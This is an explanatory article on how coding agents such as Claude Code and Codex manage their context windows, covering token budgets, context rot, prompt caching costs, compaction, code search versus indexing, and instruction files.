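# Context Management and Context Integrity in Coding Agents

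## How a coding agent uses its context window

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system that generates text by continuing the text it receives, to carry out software work step by step. A developer types a request in ordinary language, such as a description of a bug, and the agent searches the project, reads files, edits code, runs the tests and reports what it did. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The model can base each step only on the text the agent sends it, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take at once. Context management means choosing what to include in that text, what to leave out and what to remove when space runs short. Context integrity means that the text still contains every instruction and constraint the agent must follow, and that it is accurate, current and attributed to the right source.

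A context window is measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, which are often short words or parts of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that software turns text into a sequence of whole numbers, each standing for one entry in the model's vocabulary, and turns the numbers the model produces back into text. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one request, including its own output. The context is the tokens the agent sends in a given request, and it must leave room in the window for the answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a capacity of up to one million tokens, depending on the model. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

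A language model cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The program around it, called the harness, assembles each request, runs the model's tool calls and manages the context. In Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Definitions differ on what else the harness includes. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), also counts sandboxes, validators and permission boundaries, while *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), includes all code that runs between two calls to the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison in which coding harnesses with the same model differed by a factor of up to 40 in the tokens they used per solved task.

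### One bug fix, request by request

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short Claude Code session that begins with the request "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh". A 401 is the web's error code for a request without a valid login. The "token" here is a login credential that expires and needs renewal, unrelated to a language model's tokens.

When the developer presses Enter, the harness assembles the first request. The request begins with the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions on how the model should behave, use tools and format its answers. Tool definitions accompany the system prompt, and each gives a tool's name, description and arguments. The shell tool in Codex, for example, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness then adds the text of instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which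 provide standing guidance for a project, followed by a few facts about the machine and finally the developer's message. The request does not yet contain any of the project's source code.

The model's first output is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. This one asks to read the file `src/api/auth.ts`. The harness reads the file, appends the call and the file's contents to the earlier text, and sends the whole text back to the model, now 2,400 tokens longer. The model next calls for `tokens.ts`, a module that the first file imports, and the harness repeats the process. After two more file reads and a search for `refreshToken`, the model has enough information to conclude that the server invalidates the old credential too early. It outputs calls to edit `auth.ts`, add a regression test, and run the test suite. The tests pass, and the model outputs a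 message to the developer. Because this output contains no tool call, the harness stops.

This cycle is called the agent loop. If the model calls one tool at a time, the fix takes eight tool calls and nine requests, and each request contains everything in the one before. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), which describes an open-source coding agent named Pi, draws the requests as a row of blocks that grows only on the right. Codex deliberately adds only to the end of its context so that the provider can reuse computation from the previous request. According to Bolin, even when the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a new message instead of correcting the old one. The context then contains both messages, and the model has to follow the later one.

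The word "turn" causes confusion in this literature because sources define it differently. Bolin and Anthropic's glossary use it for everything from the developer's message to the agent's final answer, however many tool calls that takes. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses it for a single round trip, so a fix of this kind counts as several turns.

### Nothing carries over except what the harness resends

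The model retains nothing between requests except what training fixed in its parameters. Anthropic's API is stateless by default, so the server does not hold the conversation and the harness must send the full history every time. OpenAI's API has an optional setting that lets a request refer to an earlier response. Bolin reports that Codex does not use this setting, partly to support customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data.

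The model therefore reads an ever longer document anew for each request, even though the agent looks like one continuous collaborator. If the harness left the contents of `auth.ts` out of the seventh request, the model would produce its seventh output without the file and with no separate memory of having read it. If the harness inserted a statement that the model had already run the tests, the model would have no private record to check it against.

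The harness cannot always read what it resends. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and in Codex the harness receives part of this reasoning encrypted. It stores the encrypted block and sends it back with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it.

### Message roles

The context has an internal order. Each message in it carries a role, a label that tells the model what kind of message it is dealing with. Four roles recur:

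- **System:** standing instructions from the vendor or from whoever operates the agent.
- **User:** the person's requests.
- **Assistant:** the model's own earlier output, which the harness feeds back to it.
- **Tool:** results of tool calls, such as file contents or test output.

The application, not the model, sets each message's role, as OpenAI (2024) specified in an early description of how its models should behave. Roles also determine priority, which in Codex runs from highest to lowest as system, developer (for instructions from the application's makers), user and assistant. A tool result is a separate kind of item, with an identifier that links it to the call that produced it.

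The labels are applied more loosely than the list suggests. A message's role determines how much weight its text should get, but does not identify who wrote it. Codex sends project instructions and the name of the working directory under the user role, although the developer typed neither into the conversation. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a "system reminder". According to Anthropic, this is usually a passage between special tags inside a user message, but on some models it is a separate message with the system role. Anthropic's development kit also returns tool results in messages of the user type. A user message may therefore contain the developer's own words, a file that a colleague wrote last year, text added by the harness, or the output of a command.

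### A token budget for the fix

The simulated session lists a token count for each item. Anthropic calls the counts illustrative because real ones depend on the project, but they give a fair idea of the proportions. The table groups some items and adds a running total.

| Item, in order of appearance | Whose text it is | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| System prompt | Vendor | 4,200 | 4,200 |
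| Notes from earlier sessions | Model, in those sessions | 680 | 4,880 |
| Working directory, operating system, shell | Harness | 280 | 5,160 |
| Names of external tools | Makers of those tools | 120 | 5,280 |
| One-line descriptions of skills (instructions that load on demand) | Authors of the skills | 450 | 5,730 |
| Two instruction files, personal and project | Developer and team | 2,120 | 7,850 |
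| The request | Developer | 45 | 7,895 |
| Four source files | Project | 6,900 | 14,795 |
| Two rules that load with matching files | Team | 670 | 15,465 |
| Search results | Tool | 600 | 16,065 |
| Explanation of the bug | Model | 800 | 16,865 |
| Two edits | Model | 1,000 | 17,865 |
| Reports from a code formatter after each edit | Script that the developer set up | 220 | 18,085 |
| Test output | Tool | 1,200 | 19,285 |
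| Closing message | Model | 400 | 19,685 |

The developer's request makes up about 0.2 percent of the final context. About 7,850 tokens were in place before the developer typed anything. That count may be too low, because the simulation has no separate line for the definitions of built-in tools, which go out with every request. Source files, search results and test output together account for 44 percent of the final context, but little of this appears on the developer's screen. For example, the terminal shows a line saying that the agent read `auth.ts`, while the file's 2,400 tokens go only to the model. In Claude Code, developers can see what fills the window by running `/context`.

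At the end of the fix, the context takes up about a tenth of a 200,000-token window. A job of this size poses no difficulty, but longer ones do. The eight tool calls and the text around them added about 11,800 tokens, or roughly 1,500 per call. At that rate, a 200,000-token window would be full after about 130 calls, and a one-million-token window after about 670. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and one large file or verbose build log can add thousands of tokens at once.

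### Four places where information can lie

Much of the information relevant to a task is outside the context at any given moment. Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's information among four stores, and each holds some information relevant to the bug fix.

The **context** holds the 19,685 tokens of the table. The **session history** is the full record of the run, which the harness keeps outside the context. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a text file on the developer's disk, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes, and reads that file back when the developer resumes the session. The **environment** consists of the files and processes that the agent works on, here the corrected `auth.ts`, the new test and possibly a server running in the background. **Persistent memory** carries over from one session to the next. In Claude Code, the model writes notes, such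 as a build command that worked, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. Instruction files belong to both the environment and persistent memory, because they are files in the project that the harness loads in every session.

Of the four stores, only the context directly affects the model's next output. A fact in any other store has no effect until the harness or a tool call copies it into a request. The next day's session starts with a fresh context, so the model can take the repaired login into account only if some text in the new requests mentions it. That text may be a note from the day before, the result of a tool call, or the project's most recent commits (saved changes), which Claude Code loads at the end of the system prompt without a tool call.

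Because the stores are separate, their contents can also differ. After the edit, the file on disk contains the corrected code, while the context contains the version the model first read, followed by the edit. If the developer then changes the file by hand, the context is out of date. Claude Code appends a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. Switching to another branch, a parallel version of the project, changes the files but not the conversation. Deleting messages from the context does not undo edits to files, so Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them and lets the developer rewind the code, the conversation or both.

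### When the request no longer fits

A long task eventually produces a request larger than the context window, and the provider rejects it with an error. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* says that Claude models from 3.7 Sonnet onwards return an error instead of silently truncating when input and output together exceed the window. The error stops the work, but it is better for an agent than silent truncation because the harness can detect it and remove content from the context.

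The developer can start an empty conversation, but Earendil notes that this loses earlier decisions and unfinished work. The usual alternative is compaction, which replaces older context with a summary, a placeholder or a selected part of it. Most harnesses do this automatically as the context nears the limit, and the agent continues working from the shortened version.

Suppose the developer in the example had added "do not change the database schema" to the first message, and the fix had grown into a day's work on the whole login system. After a compaction by summary, the next request would contain the system prompt, the tool definitions, the instruction files, the summary, perhaps the latest few messages, and whatever the developer typed last. The model could reread `auth.ts` from disk whenever it needed the exact code. The session history would still contain the condition about the schema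 word for word, but the model would receive only what the summary kept of it.

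## Why room in the context window is scarce

In the login example, the harness compacted the context because the next request would not have fit in the window. A context can be too large well before that point. Models tend to use information less reliably when a lot of other text surrounds it, and every token in the context adds to the price and processing time of each later request. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one can fail to help with the others or make them worse.

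### The hard limit

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, the company's most capable. A request can contain at most 922,000 tokens, and an answer at most 128,000. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that the window limits how much the model can take in, not how much the agent can store.

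Some ordinary material takes up a lot of room. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a long page of documentation and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form, so eight such papers would fill a million-token window. Tool definitions can also be large. Those for Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to a request.

If an agent's first request contains 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the 452nd request will contain 922,000 tokens and be the last that GPT-6 Astra can accept. Few jobs need that many steps, and in most jobs the other two problems matter sooner.

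### Context rot

Context rot is the decline in how well a model uses information in its context as the context grows. The term became widely known through Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Developers had mostly tested long contexts by hiding one sentence (the "needle") in a long document (the "haystack") and asking the model about the needle. Models scored almost perfectly, but the question and the needle usually shared words, so a model could succeed by matching them.

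Chroma varied how closely the needle, the text containing the answer, resembled the question. For each pair of question and needle, it changed only the amount of surrounding text. In short contexts, the better models found even the needles that least resembled the question. As the surrounding text grew, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for those needles. Since the question and needle stayed the same, the added text must have caused the decline.

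Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and one distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer contexts. The Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers.

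In a test closer to everyday use, the models answered questions about earlier conversations. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and versions cut down to the relevant parts averaged about 300. All models did better on the short versions. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, answered that the history did not contain two dates that were there. Letting models reason before they answered raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. This comparison doesn't isolate length as well as the needle test does, because the short version also removes the need to find the relevant passages. It is still relevant to harness design, because a harness can do some of the selecting itself or leave all of it to the model.

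None of Chroma's own tests involved a coding agent. Chroma also works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has an interest in showing that long contexts work badly. The results on distractors are still worrying for coding, because an agent's context fills with near-duplicates, such as the function before and after an edit, two similar modules, or the output of a test that failed an hour ago. Chroma cites an earlier test, Latent List, in which a model tracks a series of operations on a Python list. Irrelevant operations that cancelled each other out lowered scores more than irrelevant print statements did. An edit that an agent later reverses is similar to those cancelled operations, though nobody has shown that the result carries over to coding agents.

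The models in Chroma's study are more than a year old, and there is less evidence about their successors. In April 2026 guidance, summarized in @IT's *「100万トークンはAIのコンテキストを腐らせる」 Claude Codeを賢く保つ5つの選択肢と使い分け方* (2026), Anthropic warns that context rot can still occur in Claude Code's million-token window, and that automatic compaction happens when the model is least capable because the context is then at its longest. A vendor has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, but the summary gives no measurements. Tirmazi and colleagues also treat context rot as established. They call the length beyond which quality becomes unacceptable the "effective context window", which is often much smaller than the actual window, but they cite earlier work for this and give no figure for any current model. It is reasonable to assume that the problem persists, but not that it is as severe as in 2025.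 Experiments that vary the length at which a harness compacts are more directly relevant to coding.

### The attention-budget argument

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* suggests that context rot occurs because a model has a limited "attention budget", comparable to human working memory, and every additional token uses up some of it.

Large language models are based on the transformer, which processes each token using attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to other tokens. If every token can attend to every other, *n* tokens form *n*² pairs. A context of 20,000 tokens has 400 million pairs, and one of 218,000 tokens has about 47.5 billion, which is 119 times as many pairs for 11 times the text. (In models that generate text from left to right, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This roughly halves the number of pairs, but the number still grows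 with the square of the context length.) Anthropic's argument starts from the premise that a model's ability to capture these relationships is stretched thin as their number rises.

Its second premise is that short texts are more common than long ones in training data, so a model trains less on connections that span a very long context and has fewer parameters specialized for them.

The third reason concerns how a model tracks each token's position in the text. Developers can extend a model beyond the length it was trained on by fitting the positions of a longer text into the range used in training. Chroma used a method of this kind to extend Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. According to Anthropic, such methods make the model's tracking of position somewhat less precise.

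Anthropic concludes that model performance declines gradually as the context grows rather than collapsing at a particular length. It recommends finding the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely.

The first premise is the weakest as it stands. A transformer computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so more pairs require more computation but don't necessarily make the answers worse. The missing step is probably dilution. The weights a token assigns add up to one, so any weight given to old test output is unavailable for the instruction that matters. But a model could learn to give irrelevant text almost no weight, and how well current models do this is an empirical question. The premises about training and position give more direct reasons for a decline, but they depend on how developers build models today, and more training on long texts could weaken them.

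A simple budget doesn't explain all of Chroma's results either. When Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack, all 18 models got better at finding the needle, although the number of tokens hardly changed. A single distractor hurt performance although it added only one sentence. Chroma says it cannot explain the mechanism. The number of tokens is a convenient warning sign for a harness, but their content matters too. Removing one misleading passage may help more than removing a much longer harmless one.

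### The cost of resending the context

The harness sends the whole context with every request, so the developer pays for the same text many times. For the agent that starts at 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, request number *k* contains 20,000 + 2,000(*k* − 1) tokens. Over 100 steps the input comes to

100 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 2,000,000 + 9,900,000 = 11,900,000 tokens,

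although the last request contains only 218,000. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Twice as many steps would take 43.8 million tokens, nearly four times the input.

Prompt caching makes this affordable. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a request and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. In the ideal case, the cache always holds the whole previous request, so 218,000 of the 11.9 million tokens are new and 11,682,000 are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the total is equivalent to 1,386,200 tokens at full price (218,000 + 1,168,200). Storing text in the cache usually costs a quarter more than ordinary input, which raises the total to 1,440,700, or 12 percent of the cost without caching.

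The assumption of a tenth matches most current prices. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached input on all its GPT-6 models. Anthropic does the same on most of its models but charges less on the newest ones, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. The table applies early autumn 2026 prices to the 100 steps, using Anthropic's five-minute cache and excluding output costs.

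| Model | Input, per million tokens | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache | 100 steps without cache | 100 steps with cache |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $119.00 | $14.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $119.00 | $5.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $47.60 | $3.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.20 | $23.80 | $2.88 |

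Actual savings are smaller than in the example, which assumes that 98 percent of all input comes from the cache. *What is Prompt Caching, Anyway?* cites an April 2026 measurement by the company Requesty, which found a share of 77 percent for input sent to Claude through Anthropic's API. At that share, with cached input billed at a tenth of the normal price, the input would cost about 36 percent of the uncached price. In July 2026, a new version of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to model providers, accidentally broke caching for Claude Code sessions on Amazon's cloud. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) states that, for the customers who reported the fault, the share of cache hits in active sessions fell from about 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The model's answers were unaffected, so the higher bill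 was the only sign of the fault.

Even with a perfect cache, the cost grows faster than the work. On GPT-6 Astra, repeated text accounts for four fifths of the $14.41. OpenAI also doubles the input and cache prices for the whole request once it exceeds 272,000 tokens, which the agent in the example reaches at step 128. With that surcharge, 200 steps cost about $75.50, five times as much as 100 steps. Anthropic has no such surcharge on its million-token models. *Claude Code*, Diario TI's report on Anthropic's August 2026 guidance, notes that caching makes repeated text cheaper to process but frees no room in the window.

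Summarizing a long history takes time as well as money. When the beginning of the input is cached, the provider skips most of the work of processing the input, so the answer starts sooner, but the model still has to generate its output token by token. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost and time of summarizing an 800,000-token history afresh for every query. With Claude Fable 5 and a 100,000-token summary, each query would cost $8 for input and $5 for output, and generating the summary at 65 tokens per second would take about 26 minutes. Caching could reduce the input cost, but not the output cost or the generation time. Most agents therefore keep working from a summary once they have made it, instead of going back to the full record.

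### Why changing early text forfeits the cache

For each token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, called a key and a value, which later tokens use when they attend to it. *What is Prompt Caching, Anyway?* explains that a prompt cache stores these keys and values. Because they depend on all the tokens before them, adding text at the end leaves the stored numbers valid, but changing one token near the beginning invalidates those for everything after it. The model then has to process the later text again, even if that text is unchanged.

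Removing a small amount of old text can cost a harness more than it saves. Suppose a harness running Claude Opus 5.5 replaces the first 2,000-token tool result with a 50-token placeholder at step 100. With the context unchanged, the input for that step would have cost about 5 cents. After the replacement, only the first 20,000 tokens come from the cache, the provider has to process and store the remaining 196,000 again, and the input costs about 98 cents. Each later request reads 1,950 fewer cached tokens, which saves about 0.04 cents. The harness would need some 2,400 further requests to recover the difference, far more than fit in the window. Removing old text can still make sense, but only if the harness removes a lot at once or has a reason other than saving money.

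Claude Code accordingly orders its requests from the most stable text to the least, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes. The system prompt and tool definitions come first, then the project's instruction files, then the conversation. The harness adds new instructions, such as those of a skill, at the end. Editing the main CLAUDE.md file during a session doesn't invalidate the cache, because the model keeps receiving the old version until the developer compacts, clears or restarts the session. A developer who doesn't know this may think a new rule is in force when the model has never received it. A developer who switches to another model can't reuse any of the cache, because each model has its own.

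A cache also expires if nobody uses it. Anthropic offers lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, and each use renews the lifetime. By default, Claude Code uses the one-hour lifetime for the main conversation of subscribers within their plan's limits, and the five-minute lifetime for customers who pay by the token. After a break longer than the cache's lifetime, step 100 on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.09 instead of 5 cents. Compaction also costs the most after such a break, because the model must process the full history again to summarize it.

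Cold starts are expensive, which can tempt harness developers to cut the context while the user is away. To save users money, Anthropic once had Claude Code delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, because the cache would be gone anyway. The harness was supposed to do this once per break, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept only its latest block of reasoning and lost earlier reasoning that it was meant to keep.

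### The objection from million-token windows

One could argue that this scarcity is temporary. Windows now hold a million tokens, Anthropic charges no more per token for a 900,000-token request than for a 9,000-token one, and the bug fix in the example used about 2 percent of such a window. On this view, harnesses could stop managing the context and keep everything.

A larger context window removes the hard limit as a concern for most jobs, but it does not by itself help the model use what is in the window. Anthropic expects irrelevant material to remain a problem in windows of every size for the foreseeable future, at least for users who want the best performance. This is a forecast, and better training may prove it wrong.

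A large window increases cost if the harness fills it. On Claude Opus 5.5, running 400 steps in a single context would send 167.6 million input tokens and cost about $37, even with perfect caching. Splitting the same steps into four contexts of 100, each starting at 20,000 tokens, would send 47.6 million and cost about $14. The $14 estimate leaves out the cost of writing three summaries and the time the agent would spend rereading files that the summaries dropped.

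## Choosing what enters the window

A harness can keep the context small by loading less text. Text that is never loaded cannot distract the model, and the harness doesn't have to lose part of the prompt cache to remove it later. But the model may lack something it needs, often with no sign that anything is missing. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a primer from the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts selection methods by who decides to load the text: the model, the developer, or the harness at a fixed moment. In the login fix, the harness loaded the instruction files, the developer described the bug, and the model picked the source files.

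### Searching on demand

In the login fix, the model found the relevant code by reading files and searching the project's text. The four files and the search results came to 7,500 tokens over five tool calls. Search tools usually run grep, a program that lists every line matching a pattern. The model guesses a likely term, gets the matching lines, opens a file or two, and takes its next search term from what it has just read. This needs no setup, and the results reflect the files' current contents on disk. priyanshumahey's *how ai indexes your codebase* lists Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Cline among the harnesses that work this way.

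Text search depends on guessing the right words. *CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) describes an issue in Django, a Python web framework, where adding a certain kind of database field caused a crash. The person who reported it had used a third-party package, so the report contained the word "oauth2", which appears nowhere in Django's code. The agent searched for that word. After 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens, it had opened or edited 13 files, none of them the right one, and had produced no fix. When the prompt named three candidate files, including the right one, the same agent solved the issue in 15 actions and 307,000 tokens. This is a hand-picked case, and the average saving in the paper's tests was much smaller.

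### Retrieving from an index

An index does part of the search before the task begins. Software splits the repository into chunks, and a model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and returns the chunks with the closest embeddings. In an example from Cursor, the maker of a code editor with a built-in agent, the question "where do we handle authentication?" leads to `session.ts`, a file that never uses the word "authentication".

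With an index, the login fix might begin with the question "where does the server invalidate the old credential after a refresh?" Suppose the index returns chunks totaling 424 tokens. That figure comes from an illustration in *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code* (Rogut, 2026), in which grep and file reads used 6,314 tokens to answer a question about another codebase. Before editing `auth.ts`, the model would still have to read the full file, which is 2,400 tokens. The search would take 2,824 tokens and two tool calls instead of 7,500 tokens and five, and the final context would hold about 15,000 tokens instead of 19,685.

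This is close to the best case. The model would not have seen the project's existing tests or the complete list of places that use `refreshToken`, and fetching them would cancel much of the saving. Part of the index also needs updating after every edit to the code. Rogut works for turbopuffer, a company that sells databases for embeddings.

VS Code's Copilot and Roo Code use an index, according to priyanshumahey. *Semantic Code Search* (partiaga, 2026) documents that GitLab's Duo chat does too. Two well-known harnesses have stopped using one. Rogut cites Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that early versions of Claude Code had a local database of embeddings, but repeated text search was simpler and worked better.

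Cursor kept its index for longer. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Jain (2025) reported that adding semantic search to grep raised accuracy on questions about codebases by 12.5 percent on average. The effects were smaller in a live test, where users kept 0.3 percent more of the agent's code overall and 2.6 percent more in projects with at least 1,000 files. On July 8, 2026, *Cursor Docs* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) recorded that semantic search had disappeared from Cursor's list of agent capabilities. Cursor replied in Alphayellowcat's forum thread, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, that models had become so good at text search that the index no longer helped much. Training may be part of the reason, since Cursor says in another thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, that newer models such as its own Composer 2.5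 are tuned for grep and file reads.

### Text search and indexes compared

*Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares a coding agent's performance with and without a code index, keeping the harness (SuperCoder), the model (Claude Opus 4.7), the prompts and all other tools the same. The index combines embeddings with keywords and a graph of which functions call which. Over 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, with three attempts at each, the agent solved 50.4 percent with the index and 41.9 percent without it (p = 0.003). With the index, it also averaged 28 steps instead of 36, at nearly the same cost per task.

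A second comparison in the same study suggests the index is less valuable. OpenCode, an open-source agent that has only text search and file reading, solved 45.3 percent of the tasks with the same model, and the difference between it and SuperCoder with the index could be due to chance (p = 0.087). SuperCoder without its index was also much worse than OpenCode at finding the right code. A file that needed changing was among the first five files that came up in 44 percent of its runs, compared with 75 percent for OpenCode and 85 percent for SuperCoder with the index. Part of the gain from the index may therefore have come from making up for SuperCoder's weak text search. The researchers work for the company that makes SuperCoder.

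Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the retrieved files are wrong. They ran the open-source agent OpenHands with a small Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, they put a short list of suggested files into the prompt. One list came from BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by the words they share with the query, another from an embedding model by Jina AI, and a third from CodeGrep, a model they had trained to search repositories. Precision in the table is the share of suggested files that were relevant, measured on separate tasks.

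| Source of the suggestions | Precision | Issues solved | Tokens per solved issue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 37.5% | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina embeddings | 44.5% | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 67.7% | 27.0% | 514,000 |

CodeGrep leads by only six solved issues out of 500, which is too few to mean much. The effect on token use is clearer. On the 96 issues the agent solved both with and without CodeGrep, CodeGrep's suggestions reduced token use by 15 percent. On the 94 it solved both with and without BM25, BM25's suggestions increased token use by 39 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps only when its precision is above a threshold somewhere between 45 and 68 percent. Three retrievers and one agent are limited evidence for an exact threshold, but the finding is consistent with Chroma's result that a single distractor can lower accuracy.

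An agent that reads fewer irrelevant files can also miss more of the relevant ones. In Rogut's test of Claude Code on 50 tasks, 65 percent of the files the standard version read were relevant, compared with 87 percent when he limited each read to 50 lines and added an embedding-based search tool. But the standard version found more of the relevant files because it read more widely. Embeddings did better where related code used different words, and grep did better once the agent had a good name to search for. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI generally answered more accurately with grep than with embeddings, but its 116 questions were about chat histories, not code.

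Text search is probably enough for a strong model in a project with descriptive names. An index is more likely to be worth adding when the model searches poorly or when the request and the code use different words.

### A ranked map of the repository

A repository map gives the model an overview of the project before it makes any requests. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), the open-source agent Aider builds its map with PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages. A file ranks high if many other files refer to it, especially if those files rank high themselves. Aider needs a map more than most agents do because its model cannot call tools and the user decides which files to open.

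In the login example, a map could point to `tokens.ts` using far fewer tokens than the file itself. But the map could easily leave out a file that little else refers to, such as a standalone script, even if the bug is there. Aider also rebuilds the whole prompt on every turn, including the map and the contents of open files, so it loses the benefit of the prompt cache. Bhola and colleagues dropped Aider from their comparison for that reason.

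### Instruction files

Instruction files can give the model information that would be slow to find in the code, such as which package manager the team uses. Nearly all coding agents support them, and every request includes them whether or not they matter to the task. In the login example, the two files take up 2,120 tokens in each of nine requests, or 19,080 input tokens in total.

Three studies from 2026 tested whether the files are useful. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo 124 small pull requests (proposed code changes) from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell by 29 percent and the median output by 17 percent. The researchers did not test whether the code was correct, but they checked a sample of 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

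In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested how instruction files affect the correctness of agents' work. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 established tasks and on 138 new ones from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones, and raised costs by 20 and 23 percent respectively. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19 percent. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the developer-written files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

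The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Repository overviews, which many of the files contained, did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions: no file, AGENTS.md in every request, and a set of wiki pages that the agent could open on demand. Claude Code solved 53 percent of its runs without a file and 56 percent in each of the other conditions. Codex solved 59, 57 and 53 percent, in the same order. The study used only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri estimated that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a difference of 30 points.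 He also examined the near misses and found that the agents had mostly failed because they wrote the code incorrectly, not because they lacked facts about the project.

The studies' findings on effort differ, even though Lulla and colleagues and Gloaguen and colleagues both ran Codex with versions of GPT-5.2. The content of the files may explain some of the difference. In Khatri's study, one repository's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per task without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and finished about a quarter sooner with it. In another repository, where there was little to warn about, the agent took slightly longer with the file.

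Instruction files therefore seem to do little to help an agent pass a test suite. But they can also serve purposes that a test suite rarely checks, such as getting the agent to follow the team's conventions or leave the database schema alone. The evidence on uv suggests that agents do act on such instructions, at least while the file is still in the context. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and writing down only what isn't already documented elsewhere in the project. Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor can also load a rule only when the agent opens certain files, as happened with two rules in the login example.

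### Tool definitions and skills on demand

The definitions of external tools can fill a context before the work starts. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes how a harness can defer loading them. At first the model receives only the definitions of a search tool and any tools the developer has chosen to keep loaded. When it needs another tool, it searches, and the server returns the full definitions of the three to five best matches, which the model can then call.

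Anthropic says deferral reduces token use by 85 percent for a large collection of tools. In its internal tests, deferral raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49 to 74 percent and Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. Opus 4.5 may have gained less because it was already better at ignoring tools it didn't need, though it also had less room to improve.

Each search requires an extra request, and the model must first infer that a suitable tool might exist. Anthropic therefore advises keeping the three to five most commonly used tools loaded. Claude Code defers external tools by default, according to oldeucryptoboi's *How Tool Search Defers Tools to Save Tokens*. This is why external tools took up only 120 tokens in the login example, where the context held their names but not their definitions.

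Skills also load on demand. The Thoughtworks primer warns that the model may not load a skill when it should. A rule that must always apply is safer in an instruction file.

### Limits on tool output

A single tool call can return far more text than the task needs, so harnesses cap the length of the output. Gloaguen and colleagues limited shell output in the agent Qwen Code to 2,000 tokens. CodeGrep's tools return at most 4,096 characters, 50 matches per search and 200 lines per file. The 1,200 tokens of test output in the login example would fit within the 2,000-token limit. At about four characters per token, `auth.ts` is 9,600 characters long, so the model would need at least three calls to read it with CodeGrep's tools.

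Smaller portions can also make an agent more selective. In Rogut's test, the 50-line limit alone reduced irrelevant files from about one in three of those the agent read to one in five.
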